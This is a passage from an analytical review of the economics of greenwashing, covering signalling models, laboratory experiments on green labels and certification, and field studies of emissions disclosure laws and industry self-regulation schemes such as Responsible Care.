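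These results come from Chen's model, in which investors can't check anything themselves. The decline in investment also depends on the cost of lying staying the same however much investors care. Chen interprets this cost partly as the chance of exposure times a fixed penalty. If the penalty grew with the reward, much of the problem would disappear. In Calveras and Ganuza's model, exposure wipes out the reward, so a firm whose lie might be exposed has more to lose as demand grows.

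### Customers who are harder to fool

Some firms exaggerate while doing real work. Boffa and colleagues cite evidence that companies with higher environmental, social and governance scores often greenwash more. This fits their model, in which real work and exaggeration each make the other more profitable. But if raters rely partly on what companies say about themselves, exaggeration could also be raising the scores.

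In this model, better-informed customers can lead a firm to exaggerate less but also to do less real work. Consider a case where investment and exaggeration are equally costly. If customers believe everything the firm says, it does 125 units of real work and exaggerates by another 125. If they give equal weight to the truth and the firm's message, it does 65 units and exaggerates by 32. If they see the truth perfectly, it does 56 units and doesn't exaggerate.

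In Boffa and colleagues' model, informing customers reduces real investment, but the customers who paid for the extra investment thought they were getting more than they were. These customers never learn to discount a firm's message, even though it exaggerates by a predictable amount. Investors in Chen's model do discount such messages, which is why exaggeration takes money away from honest firms. Boffa and colleagues' result therefore seems more relevant to casual shoppers than to professional investors.

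Punishing exaggeration involves the same trade-off, but the loss of real work can be small. When customers give truth and message equal weight, doubling the cost of exaggeration cuts it from 32 to 15, while real work falls only from 65 to 60. Boffa and colleagues suggest combining such policies with minimum standards for real investment, which could prevent that loss.

### Making certification compulsory

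A minimum standard can remove information. Espínola-Arredondo, Garrido and Munoz-Garcia argue that mandatory certification can hinder the flow of information to consumers. This could happen in the reference game if a certificate requires a real investment costing 120. When the certificate is voluntary, only the 30 committed firms get one, so customers who care about motive pay each of them 100. If the law requires it and all 100 firms comply, the certificate no longer identifies the committed firms. The same customers then pay each firm 30, and a committed firm's net gain falls from 85 to 15.

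Customers who care only about hens would prefer the compulsory certificate, because every barn would meet the standard. They would have more reason to object if firms could pass with a cosmetic measure. A committed firm could then no longer stand out by being certified and would need another way to show that it had done more than the law required.

### When more information does help

More information reliably increases real investment when it makes a false claim less likely to bring the same reward as a true one. An unannounced barn inspection can do this, but another page in a firm's own report may not. Observers must also receive the information in a form they will act on even if they already trust the firm, which is easier with proof than with a score. Firms must also be unable to offset the information, for example by hiding bad news.

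The expected cost of lying must also rise with demand. In Chen's example, it must be at least twice R to keep every claim honest. If the lie itself costs 20 and exposure adds a penalty of 160, inspectors must catch half of all lies at R = 50 and seven in eight at R = 80. A campaign that persuades investors to care more therefore needs to be matched by better inspections or heavier penalties.

A large buyer could help without inspecting anything if expectations are what keep firms from investing. With a detection rate of 0.5 and an investment cost of 30, swing firms stay dirty because a clean record earns only 40, so investing would gain them only 20. If a supermarket chain guaranteed its suppliers 86 for a clean record, they would gain 43 by investing, which is enough to cover the cost. The guarantee would cost the chain no more than a clean record was then worth, if enough suppliers believed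 the chain would pay.

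## What happens when these markets are run in the laboratory?

The models described so far mostly assume that a firm fakes whenever faking is profitable, and that buyers discount a doubtful claim by exactly the chance that it is false. Economists can test both assumptions by paying volunteers to act as sellers and buyers. The experimenters know which claims are false and can change the detection rate while keeping the rest of the market the same.

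### Four markets with a hidden quality

Cason and Gangadharan (1999, published in a journal in 2002), in *Environmental Labeling and Incomplete Consumer Information in Laboratory Markets*, ran an early experiment of this kind. They paid buyers more for a clean good than for an ordinary one, so every buyer wanted quality, but none could see it before buying. Etilé and Teyssier (2012), in *Signaling Corporate Social Responsibility*, point out that buyers learned the quality at the end of each round. The product was therefore an experience good, like wine.

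Etilé and Teyssier ran 22 sessions in Paris, each with eight sellers and twelve buyers who traded an imaginary product for 20 rounds. Each unit cost the seller at least 20 points to make, and eight points were worth a euro. A seller could choose a higher cost, and the researchers gave the difference to a charity, such as the Red Cross, for every unit sold. The product's hidden quality was this real donation, which the researchers never revealed to buyers. Some buyers cared about it and others didn't. Before trading, all the participants decided how much of 50 points to give to charity, which showed the researchers who was generous.

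Some sessions had no labels. In the rest, sellers could use a label that stood for a donation of at least 5 points per unit. In the certification sessions, only sellers who gave that much could use it. In the claim sessions, any seller could use it, but a false label had a one-in-three chance of appearing with a warning. The reputation sessions worked the same way, except that each seller kept an identifying letter, so buyers could remember who had lied.

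In *Does a market with green goods voluntarily internalize externalities?*, Fernandes and Valente (2018) used harm to other people instead of donations. They put 120 participants into groups of three sellers and three buyers for 20 rounds. A green unit cost 50 points to make and a brown one 40, and either was worth 100 to its buyer. Each brown unit sold took 10 points from each of the other two buyers. In one version, sellers could call anything green, and nobody found out the truth until the end. In another, they could also buy a truthful certificate for 2 points a round. In the third, every label was true.

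*Fool Me if You Want*, a working paper by Dini, describes an experiment with real products that began in Bologna in January 2024, with 154 sellers and 154 buyers. Each seller received a household product, such as coffee or soap, that was equally likely to be green or conventional. Sellers of conventional products could add a false green claim, which cost €0.05 and raised the price. An inspector checked either 1% or 50% of products. A seller caught lying paid a fine of €0.60, and the buyer got the product without the claim, at the lower price. Buyers never learned whether anyone had checked. Some took their purchases home in packaging that hid whether the product was green or conventional.

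### What brought out real investment

Cason and Gangadharan found that the market failed when buyers had no information. Reputations and unverified claims sometimes increased the number of clean goods, but only having an outside body verify claims for a fee worked reliably. Unverified claims were more likely to work in this experiment than they would be for cage-free eggs, because buyers in the experiment soon discovered what they had bought.

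Etilé and Teyssier removed that advantage, and the difference between certification and unverified claims became much larger. Their figures are in points and cover rounds 6 to 20, after prices had settled. The profits exclude the fixed 50 points each seller received every round.

| | No labels | Certification | Claims | Claims with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled share of sales | – | 28.4% | 92.6% | 64.7% |
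| Price, labeled / unlabeled | – / 22.50 | 27.39 / 21.31 | 23.53 / 22.57 | 23.16 / 20.24 |
| Donation per unit, labeled / unlabeled | – / 0.39 | 5.18 / 0.05 | 0.59 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.01 |
| Donation per unit, all sales | 0.39 | 1.50 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Trading profit of all eight sellers, per round | 102 | 78 | 144 | 84 |

Certification nearly quadrupled the average donation, even though most buyers chose the cheaper, unlabeled product. Certified sellers gave little more than the minimum of 5. Without certification, almost every seller used the label and hardly anyone gave more. Neither version of the unverified claim raised donations significantly above the level without labels.

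The reference game would predict this. A false label cost nothing and carried no fine, so k and F were both zero. Certified goods sold for about 6 points more than unlabeled ones, and the donation cost 5 points. Inspectors exposed a third of false labels, but they would have had to expose about 80% to deter lying.

Fernandes and Valente also found widespread lying. When nobody could check, sellers described 69.4% of their offers as green, but only 15.6% were. Honesty declined over time, with the share of truly green offers falling from 44.4% in the first round to zero in the last. Over the whole game, truly green goods made up 10.3% of sales.

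Certificates raised that share to 25.8%, and truthful labels for everything raised it to 18.1%. The difference is not statistically significant, so certificates did about as well as truthful labels. Most of the market was still brown even with truthful labels. In those sessions, green goods sold for 9.1 points more than brown ones but cost 10 points more to make (Fernandes and Valente, 2018, *When Is Green Too Rosy?*). Fernandes and Valente (2021), in *What you get is not what you paid for*, also report that the premium seldom covered the extra cost.

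In the terms of the reference game, the reward R was about 9 and the cost C was 10, so a seller who cared only about profit had no reason to go green, however well informed buyers were. Informing buyers can stop fakes from earning the reward, but it can't make going green profitable when the reward is smaller than the cost. The few sellers who made green goods when nobody could check were presumably committed, since they gave up 10 points a unit for a claim they could have made anyway.

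### Did reputation separate the sellers?

*Signaling Corporate Social Responsibility* (Etilé and Teyssier, 2016), the published version of the Paris experiment, reports that only certification produced a separating equilibrium. The working paper had reported that reputation did too. A change of definition seems to explain the difference.

In 2012, Etilé and Teyssier counted a market as separating if labeled goods had a higher price and significantly higher quality than unlabeled ones. The reputation sessions met this definition, with a donation of 0.66 for labeled units and 0.01 for unlabeled ones. In 2016, they required labeled goods to meet the minimum standard, a donation of 5. Certified goods met it with a donation of 5.18, but labeled goods in the reputation sessions fell far short.

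The stricter definition seems better for a buyer who wants to know whether a label is true. Reputation produced a gap between labeled and unlabeled goods mainly because unlabeled goods got worse, falling from 0.39 in sessions without labels to 0.01. Buyers who chose the labeled product in the reputation sessions got more than buyers who didn't, but only about an eighth of what the label stood for.

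The charity decision before trading also shows whether generous sellers acted differently from the rest. Under certification, each extra 10 points a seller had given away beforehand raised the chance of a certified offer by about 11 percentage points. With reputation, earlier generosity did not significantly predict how much sellers donated or whether they labeled their goods honestly.

### Sellers and the risk of being caught

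The Bologna experiment tests the detection cutoff directly. Dini calculated that a false claim pays only if the detection rate is below

(q₁P₁ − q₀P₀ − D) / (q₁P₁ − q₀P₀ + f).

Here P₁ and P₀ are the prices with and without the green claim, q₁ and q₀ are the chances of making a sale at those prices, D is the cost of the claim, and f is the fine. This is the reference game's cutoff, (R − k)/(R + F), where R is the extra revenue a seller can expect from the claim.

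Chocolate sold for €3.00 with the claim and €1.80 without it. Dini had set the prices so that about half of buyers should accept either one, which makes the expected extra revenue €0.60. The cutoff is then (0.60 − 0.05)/(0.60 + 0.60), or 46%. The last column of the table uses the same formula to calculate a seller's expected gain or loss from faking when inspectors checked half of all products.

| Product | Price gap | Cutoff | Sellers who faked at 1% detection | Sellers who faked at 50% detection | Expected gain from faking at 50% |
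|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | €1.60 | 54% | 74% | 57% | +€0.05 |
| Chocolate | €1.20 | 46% | 74% | 62% | −€0.05 |
| Cola | €0.70 | 32% | 48% | 37% | −€0.18 |
| Dishwashing liquid | €0.70 | 32% | 67% | 37% | −€0.18 |
| Toothpaste | €0.70 | 32% | 65% | 31% | −€0.18 |
| Cotton buds | €0.50 | 24% | 63% | 22% | −€0.23 |
| Soap | €0.35 | 16% | 35% | 20% | −€0.26 |

If sellers had followed the formula exactly, all of them would have faked at 1% detection, and at 50% they would have faked only coffee. Instead, 62.6% of sellers with a conventional product faked at the lower rate and 38.2% at the higher one. Higher detection clearly reduced faking, but there was no sharp threshold. At 50% detection, sellers faked chocolate and coffee at similar rates, even though the two products fall on opposite sides of the formula's cutoff. The difference between them was worth only 10 cents to a seller.

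Sellers responded to the size of the incentive. At 50% detection, they faked most often when faking cost the least and least often when it cost the most. A regulator should probably expect better detection to reduce faking gradually, starting well before detection reaches the cutoff, with some faking continuing beyond it.

Honesty explains part of the shortfall at 1% detection. About a fifth of sellers cited ethics as a motive, and they faked 32% of the time under weak enforcement and 24% under strong, compared with 74% and 41% for sellers who cited earnings. In Dini's statistical model, an ethical motive lowered the chance of faking by 35 percentage points, while raising detection from 1% to 50% lowered it by 22. But sellers gave their reasons after the game, so some may have described their behaviour in a flattering way.

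Less faking doesn't necessarily mean more real investment. Dini assigned sellers their products, so a seller deterred from faking could only sell a conventional product honestly. In Paris, where sellers chose their own donations, exposure made them more cautious about claims. A seller exposed in one round of the reputation sessions was about 4 percentage points less likely to use the label in the next round and asked about 2.4 points less for a labeled product. But average donations were barely higher than in sessions without labels.

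### How much buyers discounted doubtful claims

Two sets of sessions run by Fernandes and Valente provide the clearest evidence that buyers discount green claims too little. With truthful labels, buyers paid about 9 points extra for a green good. When sellers could lie freely, goods announced as green had an average price of 51, against 46.2 for brown ones, a premium of nearly 5. Only 22% of those green offers were genuine, so a buyer willing to pay 9 extra for a good that was certain to be green should have paid only about 2 extra.

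Buyers couldn't learn the true share during the game, so they had to guess it. But the instructions told them that green goods cost more to make and that nobody would check. They seem to have expected some sellers to lie but to have underestimated how many.

Reliable certificates may have made buyers more careful. When certificates were available, goods announced as green and goods announced as brown did not differ significantly in price in a simple comparison, while certified goods sold for more than the rest. A regression that allowed for certification still showed a premium for green claims in general, so buyers may not have ignored uncertified claims altogether.

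In Paris, buyers could have spotted many false labels from the price alone. Each unit cost 20 to make, plus a donation of 5 if the label was true, and sellers could not charge less than a unit's cost. Any labeled unit priced below 25 was therefore mislabeled. In the claim sessions, 46% of labeled sales were at a price of 21 and another 22% at 22.

This doesn't prove that buyers believed those labels. Most sales were at 21 or 22 even without labels, so many buyers may have been choosing the cheapest unit. Etilé and Teyssier do find a "halo" effect, in which the mere presence of a label led buyers to pay more. Sellers' trading profits were about 41% higher in the claim sessions than in those without labels, while donations hardly changed. The regressions confirm the rise in profits, but a comparison of average prices across sessions found no significant difference, so the halo effect may be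 smaller than the profits suggest.

Buyers reacted to warnings. A seller with a false label won 13.65% of the market on average when inspectors missed the label, compared with 8.81% when they exposed it. Even at prices below 25, where buyers could have worked out the same information without the warning, it cut sales by more than a third. In the reputation sessions, however, exposure in one round had no significant effect on a seller's sales in the next, although buyers could see that it was the same seller.

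In Dini's experiment, buyers accepted 43.4% of products claimed to be green when the chance of detecting a false claim was 1%, and 44% when it was 50%, although false claims were much more common at 1%. They bought 70 fakes at the lower detection rate and 20 at the higher, paying about a euro extra for each. Yet buyers were not naive about sellers, since they slightly overestimated the amount of faking when Dini asked them afterwards whether sellers would have faked each product.

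Buyers who expected fake green claims did not reliably avoid them. Under strong enforcement, those who thought sellers would fake a product's green claim were about 10 percentage points less likely to have bought the product with that claim, but under weak enforcement they were about 9 points more likely. Neither difference quite reaches statistical significance. The pattern under weak enforcement came from buyers who cared less about the environment, and Dini suggests that they may have been confused about how enforcement worked. Buyers were asked about faking only after their purchases, so we can't tell from their answers what they were thinking when they bought.

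Before seeing the prices, though, the same buyers had stated the most they would pay, and in those answers they discounted green claims quite sensibly. They offered an average of €2.36 for green-claimed products at 1% detection and €2.55 at 50%. Other participants, who knew that every claim was true, offered €2.63. The average for conventional products was €1.96, so the green premium was about €0.67 with full verification and €0.40 at 1% detection, or 40% lower. About 38% of green claims were false at that detection rate, so a fully informed buyer would have applied a similar discount.

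The difference between the purchase rates also has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a response of 6 or 7 points. Given this and the stated values, the Bologna buyers seem less indifferent to enforcement than Dini concludes. Fernandes and Valente's prices are stronger evidence of misplaced trust.

### What trusting buyers do to the reward

In the reference game, imitation stops spreading because each new fake claim lowers the reward for every claim. When buyers discount claims too little, the reward stays closer to R however many firms are faking, so imitation is less limited.

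Fernandes and Valente's prices give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Buyers paid a premium of nearly 5 when certain greenness was worth 9 and the evidence justified 2. A market would produce that premium if buyers took about 40% of claims at face value and discounted the rest correctly. If buyers did the same in the reference game, with 30 committed firms in 100 and no checks, a claim would earn 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 30 = 58 instead of 30, and each imitator would net 38 instead of 10. If only 10 firms were committed, all 90 others would imitate them, rather than only 40.

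Inspection then has less effect until it is nearly good enough. The next table again uses a penalty of 100 and 30 committed firms.

| Detection rate (d) | Imitators if buyers discount fully | Imitators if buyers take 40% of claims at face value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 67 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 38 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 17 | 39 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Faking still ends at a detection rate of 0.4, because that cutoff already assumed that observers believe every claim inspectors haven't exposed. But faking doesn't begin to fall until detection reaches about 0.26, compared with 0.09 when buyers discount fully. A regulator who counted on buyers' scepticism would therefore have to raise detection further than expected before faking began to fall.

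The weak reaction to exposure in Paris matters more, because it changes the cutoff itself. Among offers priced at 25 or more, where a label could have been true, a warning cut sales in the claim sessions by 56%. If exposure removes only 56% of the reward, the cutoff at a penalty of 100 rises from 0.4 to 80/156, or about 0.51. Without a separate penalty, no detection rate would be high enough. With a penalty of 700, the cutoff hardly changes. This is another reason to prefer fines that don't depend on how customers react.

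### Students, small sums and a change of wording

In Bologna, 92% of the participants were students. Participants earned an average of €11.70 there, €23.20 in Paris and about £14 in the experiment by Fernandes and Valente. At these stakes, a seller gave up little money by being honest. A company with millions at stake might find honesty harder, although it could also lose far more than 60 cents if caught.

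Etilé and Teyssier point out that their sellers and buyers came from the same pool and so were equally generous on average, which may have given unverified claims a better chance than in a real market. They suggest repeating the experiment with company managers as sellers. The buyers may be unrepresentative too. A professional investor would probably notice that a price of 21 can't cover a cost of 25, while a shopper in a hurry might pay less attention than a student who has no other task.

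The wording of the instructions can matter more than the incentives. In *When Is Green Too Rosy?*, Fernandes and Valente called the goods A and B in the instructions for their main experiment. They compared the sessions with truthful labels to new ones in which the instructions called the goods green and brown and said that brown goods harmed the environment. Costs and payoffs stayed the same, but green goods' share of sales rose from 18.1% to 70%. They consider the lower figure more realistic because green products have only a small share of most real markets.

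This makes the levels in all of these experiments a poor guide to any real industry. The Bologna result, for example, doesn't show that 38% of firms will fake when inspectors check half of all claims. The comparisons between treatments are more reliable because researchers kept the wording and the type of participant constant while they changed the rules. Verification outperformed unverified claims in every experiment that compared them, whether the hidden quality was a payment to the buyer, a gift to charity or harm to other players.

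Imitation was also unusually easy in these markets, because a false claim cost nothing, or at most 5 cents, so k was close to zero throughout. None of the researchers tested what happens when a fake is expensive, as when a grocer has to convert a showcase barn, or what happens when an honest seller can spend more to stand out.

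## Do responsibility claims separate companies in the field?

Outside the laboratory, researchers seldom know which claims are false, so they look for indirect evidence. For example, they check whether companies claim less once lying becomes riskier, or whether companies that join a responsibility scheme behave better afterward.

Responsibility claims are now so common that they do little to distinguish one company from another. Among the 150 largest non-financial companies in the US, the share that mentioned wider social aims in their letters to shareholders rose from 20% in the 1980s to 90% in 2020, according to research cited in *Nothing but the Truth?* (de Bettignies, Liu and Robinson, 2020). If only 30% of these companies were committed to such aims, at least two-thirds of those mentioning them in 2020 would be profit-only firms.

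De Bettignies and colleagues argue that having better data about themselves can be enough to make companies more careful about claims that nobody can check, even if they are free to keep the data private.

### How silence can give a firm away

In the model, a firm first says whether it is committed, which costs nothing. It may then obtain verifiable figures about its own conduct, such as its greenhouse gas emissions, that prove whether it is committed. The firm can publish its figures or say that it has none, but it can't falsify them. If it publishes none, buyers never find out whether it was hiding bad ones.

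In the terms of the reference game, a firm earns nothing if it admits it isn't committed and loses F if buyers know it has lied. If buyers are unsure about its claim, it receives an average of R and −F, weighted by how likely the claim is to be true or false. Let h be the probability that a firm holds figures.

A committed firm publishes any figures it has, while a profit-only firm hides its own. So when a firm says it has no figures, buyers have to judge whether it happens to have none or is hiding them. The more common it is for firms to have figures, the more suspicious this claim becomes.

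Suppose 30 of 100 firms are committed, R is 100 and F is 30. If no firm had figures, all 100 would claim to be committed, and each claim would earn 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 30 = 9. If half of the firms have figures, 15 committed firms publish theirs and earn 100, and the other 15 committed firms stay silent. If all 70 profit-only firms still claimed to be committed, a claim without figures would lose about 7. So 20 of them admit that they aren't committed, which leaves 50 false claims, each earning no more than an admission would.

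| Chance that a firm holds figures (h) | Profit-only firms making a false claim | Value of a claim without figures | Average reward of a committed firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 0 | – | 100 |

False claims start to fall once h passes 1 − (1 − φ)F/(φR), which is 0.3 in this example. If buyers didn't mind being lied to, F would be zero and the threshold would be 1, so every profit-only firm would keep lying unless every firm had figures. Private data therefore helps only if buyers hold a suspected lie against a firm.

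Claims alone never completely separate the two types of firm. If no profit-only firm lied, buyers would believe every claim and attribute silence to missing data, so any one firm could lie safely.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model of audits, the threat of punishment encouraged silence. In the model discussed here, buyers treat silence after a claim as a bad sign. This model predicts fewer false claims when firms have better data, but it doesn't predict whether more hens will leave their cages, because it assumes firms can't change their conduct.

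### Britain's emissions rule

De Bettignies and colleagues tested the prediction on a 2013 British law that required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions each year. Companies had to report only the information that was "practical" for them to obtain, and had to explain any omissions. Many used this exemption, or at least didn't report clearly. In 2020, only 75% of the 150 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange clearly disclosed their emissions in their financial reports. The law therefore pushed companies to measure their emissions but left them a way to keep the results private, which in the model means a higher h.

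The researchers measured claims using an environmental score from the data company Refinitiv. It runs from 0 to 100 and combines 137 indicators, drawn mainly from companies' own reports and websites. The researchers compared British companies with companies in 15 other European countries from 2005 to 2015. They counted 2011 as the start of the policy because the government published its plans that summer.

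After 2011, scores rose by about 8 points in Britain and 13 elsewhere. British companies still claimed more than before, but about 5 points less than they would have if their scores had kept pace with the others.

The second test used only British companies. CDP, a charity that collects environmental data, lets companies choose whether to make their answers public. The researchers treated companies that made their answers public in at least three of the four years from 2010 to 2013 as probably committed, and the rest as probably uncommitted. They expected the law to restrain the second group more.

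| Comparison | Simplest estimate with company characteristics | Comparing each company with its own past | The same, after reweighting to make the groups more alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain against 15 other countries | −4.8 | −3.2 | −4.9 |
| Rare disclosers against frequent disclosers, within Britain | −5.0 | −3.5 | −5.6 |

All the figures are points on the 100-point scale, and only the −3.5 is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The effects are modest relative to the 26-point standard deviation of British scores, but a company's claims did become a better guide to whether it would publish its emissions. After allowing for size and other characteristics, frequent disclosers scored about 13 points higher than rare disclosers before 2011 and about 18 points higher afterwards.

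The comparison between countries is the stronger of the two. British companies' scores moved in parallel with other companies' scores before 2011, and the effect was weaker or absent for non-environmental claims, which the law didn't cover. The effect also remained when the researchers excluded countries that had introduced relevant policies of their own.

The comparison within Britain has a timing problem. The researchers sorted companies by their behaviour from 2010 to 2013, but the "after" period begins in 2011. A company that lost interest in environmental reporting in 2011 would have made fewer claims and been classed as a rare discloser, regardless of the law's effect. The test also can't confirm the model's prediction that the law left honest companies' claims unchanged, because the frequent disclosers served as the comparison group.

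Neither test measured what companies did. Slower growth in claims could mean less exaggeration, but some companies with a mixed record may have said less to avoid trouble, as Lyon and Maxwell would expect. De Bettignies and colleagues suggest that governments might get more truthful claims by helping companies obtain data, without the expense of compulsory disclosure. The results make that plausible, although a law that requires companies to explain missing figures already does more than help them.

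### Joining without improving

Other researchers have looked directly at companies' conduct. In 1989, five years after the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, the main US chemical trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. Public opinion of the industry was poor and getting worse. Every member had to adopt the programme's six codes, which covered more than 100 management practices.

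The codes required companies to set up certain management processes but didn't specify the results they had to achieve. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a company for falling short. In the reference game, this would mean a very low k and almost no detection or penalty, so profit-only firms should join freely.

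King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants had to report to the US government, giving more weight to more dangerous chemicals. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

Companies that joined were dirtier than their competitors on this measure. They also tended to be larger and better known, and to work in dirtier parts of the industry. An outsider who knew these results should have thought slightly worse of a company for being a member, whereas membership would have been uninformative if committed and profit-only firms had joined at the same rate.

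A dirty company may join because it wants help, so it matters more whether members improved after joining. They improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own past, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were more confident that the programme hadn't made members improve faster. Members may also have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

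The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public pressure towards companies outside it. If so, members were getting some of the reward for responsible conduct while their competitors did more to cut emissions.

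Later research reached a similar conclusion. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants and adjusted for companies choosing whether to join. It found no reduction in members' pollution compared with similar plants outside the programme.

The nuclear power industry shows that a trade body can do better. Its association inspected plants and could pass its findings to the government regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator then ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite research that judged this scheme highly successful, although it had fewer members and they competed less with one another. Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King later argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*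 that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

Investment funds are a second example of joining without improving. Fund managers can sign the United Nations Principles for Responsible Investment, which commit them to consider environmental and social issues. De Bettignies and colleagues cite Kim and Yoon (2023), who found that managers who signed attracted more money, but that their funds didn't achieve higher environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores. This looks like pooling, with managers rewarded for a signature that required little of them. ESG scores are less direct evidence than plant emissions, though, because a fund with low-scoring shares in a polluting company might be keeping its promise by using its votes to push the company to improve.

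### Good prospects rather than good motives

Actual spending should be harder to fake than a signature, and it does seem to carry information, though that information may be about a company's financial prospects rather than its responsibility. Lys, Naughton and Wang (2015), in *Signaling Through Corporate Accountability Reporting*, found that companies spend more on responsibility when they expect strong financial results. Managers know more about their company's prospects than outsiders do, so investors can learn something from the spending even if it doesn't raise profits.

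An investor can use this signal to help predict next year's earnings, but a shopper can't use it to judge whether the managers care about hens, because a profit-only firm that expects a good year may spend more than a committed one that expects a bad year. Wu and colleagues' model has a similar budget problem, in which a committed firm that is short of money can't prove its motive. The shopper could also be disappointed later, since spending that follows a company's prospects would probably shrink when they worsen.

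These findings also affect how to interpret the common observation that responsible companies make more money. If managers spend more on responsibility because they expect the company to do well, the later profits don't show that the spending caused them.

### What exposure costs

Claims that cost little to make could still be honest if companies lost enough money when false ones were exposed. Ongena, Akyildirim and colleagues found that share prices fell by an average of 0.63% after greenwashing incidents, which would be a $63 million loss for a company worth $10 billion. That is noticeable, but the average covers only cases that became public. It also reflects everything investors expect to follow, including fines and legal costs, so it doesn't show how much customers care.

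Evidence on the public's response is discouraging. In *Climate pledges and greenwashing*, Battocletti, Desiato and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to information about companies' climate pledges and concluded that providing this information "does not work". This fits the laboratory finding that buyers barely punished a seller who had lied in the previous round. If investors react mainly to expected fines, and customers hardly react at all, weakening the law would remove much of the penalty for misleading claims.

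To deter lying, the penalty for it also has to be larger than the penalty for telling the truth. De Bettignies and colleagues cite evidence that companies with the worst emissions pay more to raise money once they disclose them. Suppose an honest polluter loses 1% of its value by publishing its emissions, and a dishonest one would lose the same 1% if exposed. The dishonest company is better off on average, because it might not be exposed. Researchers who measure only the loss after exposure will therefore overestimate how strongly investors discourage lying.

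### Which companies count as greenwashers?

Estimates of greenwashing depend heavily on who makes them. In 2010, TerraChoice, an environmental marketing firm, examined 5,296 products sold in large North American shops and judged that 95% of the "greener" ones carried false or misleading claims. Because nearly all of them failed, TerraChoice's standard can't identify the worst sellers.

Many researchers instead measure the gap between what a company says and what it does. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* tests how much the result depends on the choice of rating. It covers 200 large European companies in energy, materials, industry and utilities in 2023. For each company, it takes a rating of environmental disclosure and subtracts a performance score based on emissions per unit of revenue. Both scores are relative to other companies in the same sector, and a positive difference counts as greenwashing.

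The first version uses CDP's climate grade as the disclosure rating, and the second uses the environmental score from LSEG, which now owns Refinitiv. Both versions use the same companies and emissions figures, but the two sets of gaps have a correlation of only 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Because the same emissions figures make up half of each gap, the two ratings themselves probably agree even less.

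| Company characteristic | Change in the gap, CDP rating | Change in the gap, LSEG rating |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a leading share index | +0.78 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Uses more renewable energy | −0.31 | −0.26 |
| Invests more in environmental projects | −0.22 | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Supports a voluntary climate-reporting framework | +0.86 | +0.93 |

When greenwashing is measured with CDP's grade, membership of a leading share index, such as the FTSE 100, is one of its strongest predictors, but the effect disappears with LSEG's score. The index result is therefore weak evidence that the pressure of being well known makes companies exaggerate. The result for the climate-reporting framework holds under both ratings, but the size of the effect is uncertain because only 19 of the 200 companies didn't support the framework.

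The renewable energy result is the most stable, and *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* treats it as evidence that costly signals keep companies honest. There may be a simpler explanation. The emissions figures include emissions from the electricity a company buys, so switching to renewable power can improve measured performance and narrow the gap even if the company exaggerates as much as before.

The gap also doesn't reliably distinguish dishonesty from candour. A steelmaker that reports its very high emissions fully and accurately can earn a good disclosure grade, but the formula then counts it as a greenwasher because its performance is poor. Since the formula compares companies only with one another, the average gap in each sector is always zero, so some companies would have a positive gap even if none had ever lied.

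These doubts matter less for the British study, although it also used the Refinitiv score. De Bettignies and colleagues only needed to measure how much companies claimed and how that changed after a law, which requires much less of a rating than naming individual greenwashers does. The researchers also got a similar result with scores from another rating company, Sustainalytics.

### Predicting emissions from company accounts

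*The Price of Greenwashing* (2026) tries to avoid ratings. It trains a machine-learning model to predict a US company's emissions from its size, profits, debts, capital spending and stock market value. If a company reports lower emissions than the model predicts, the paper counts the shortfall as deception. Among 319 companies, those with larger shortfalls had lower market values and profits the following year. The paper presents this as proof that "institutional capital actively prices environmental deception".

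The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because the calculation includes no company's environmental claims. The emissions figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency, and the paper uses the same figures both as the true values for training the model and as the reports to be checked for deception. If a company really cut its emissions by closing a coal boiler, its figures would fall below the model's prediction and it would look more deceptive. In the reference game, this would be a false alarm, and the most committed firms would be the most likely to set one off.

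The model's predictions are also very imprecise. For companies outside its training data, they were off by an average of 13.4 million tonnes, while the median company in the training data emitted 0.9 million. The accounts it uses don't identify a company's industry or technology, so a power company that burns coal and one that mostly runs wind farms could get the same prediction. Any model that predicts too high for some companies and too low for others will put a large share of companies below their predictions, and that share can easily pass half when a few huge polluters pull the predictions up. The paper's finding that 59.6% of companies reported lower emissions than predicted could therefore arise without the widespread under-reporting the paper infers from it.

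The link between shortfalls and market value may partly result from how the model predicts emissions. One of its inputs is a company's earlier market value relative to its assets, and it tends to predict lower emissions for the most highly valued companies, which makes them less likely to show a shortfall. Highly valued companies also tend to stay highly valued, so shortfalls would be associated with low values the next year even if investors knew nothing about emissions. The main regression doesn't control for earlier market value, which would have been the obvious way to check for this.

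The size of the estimated penalty is another reason for doubt. For a large company, a shortfall of 27 million tonnes would be associated with a fall of about 0.3 in relative market value, a fifth of the average. Investors would have to punish companies about thirty times as severely for a suspicion they had no direct way of forming as for the average public greenwashing incident.

A sound test compares companies' claims with a separate record of what they did. Kim and Lyon (2011), whom de Bettignies and colleagues cite, compared the emissions that US electric utilities reported to a voluntary government register with emissions calculated from the fuel the utilities had burned, and found that the two differed. Few industries have such a record. King and Lenox could study chemical companies because US law made those companies report toxic emissions for each plant, but warned that a similar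 study would be almost impossible in many industries.

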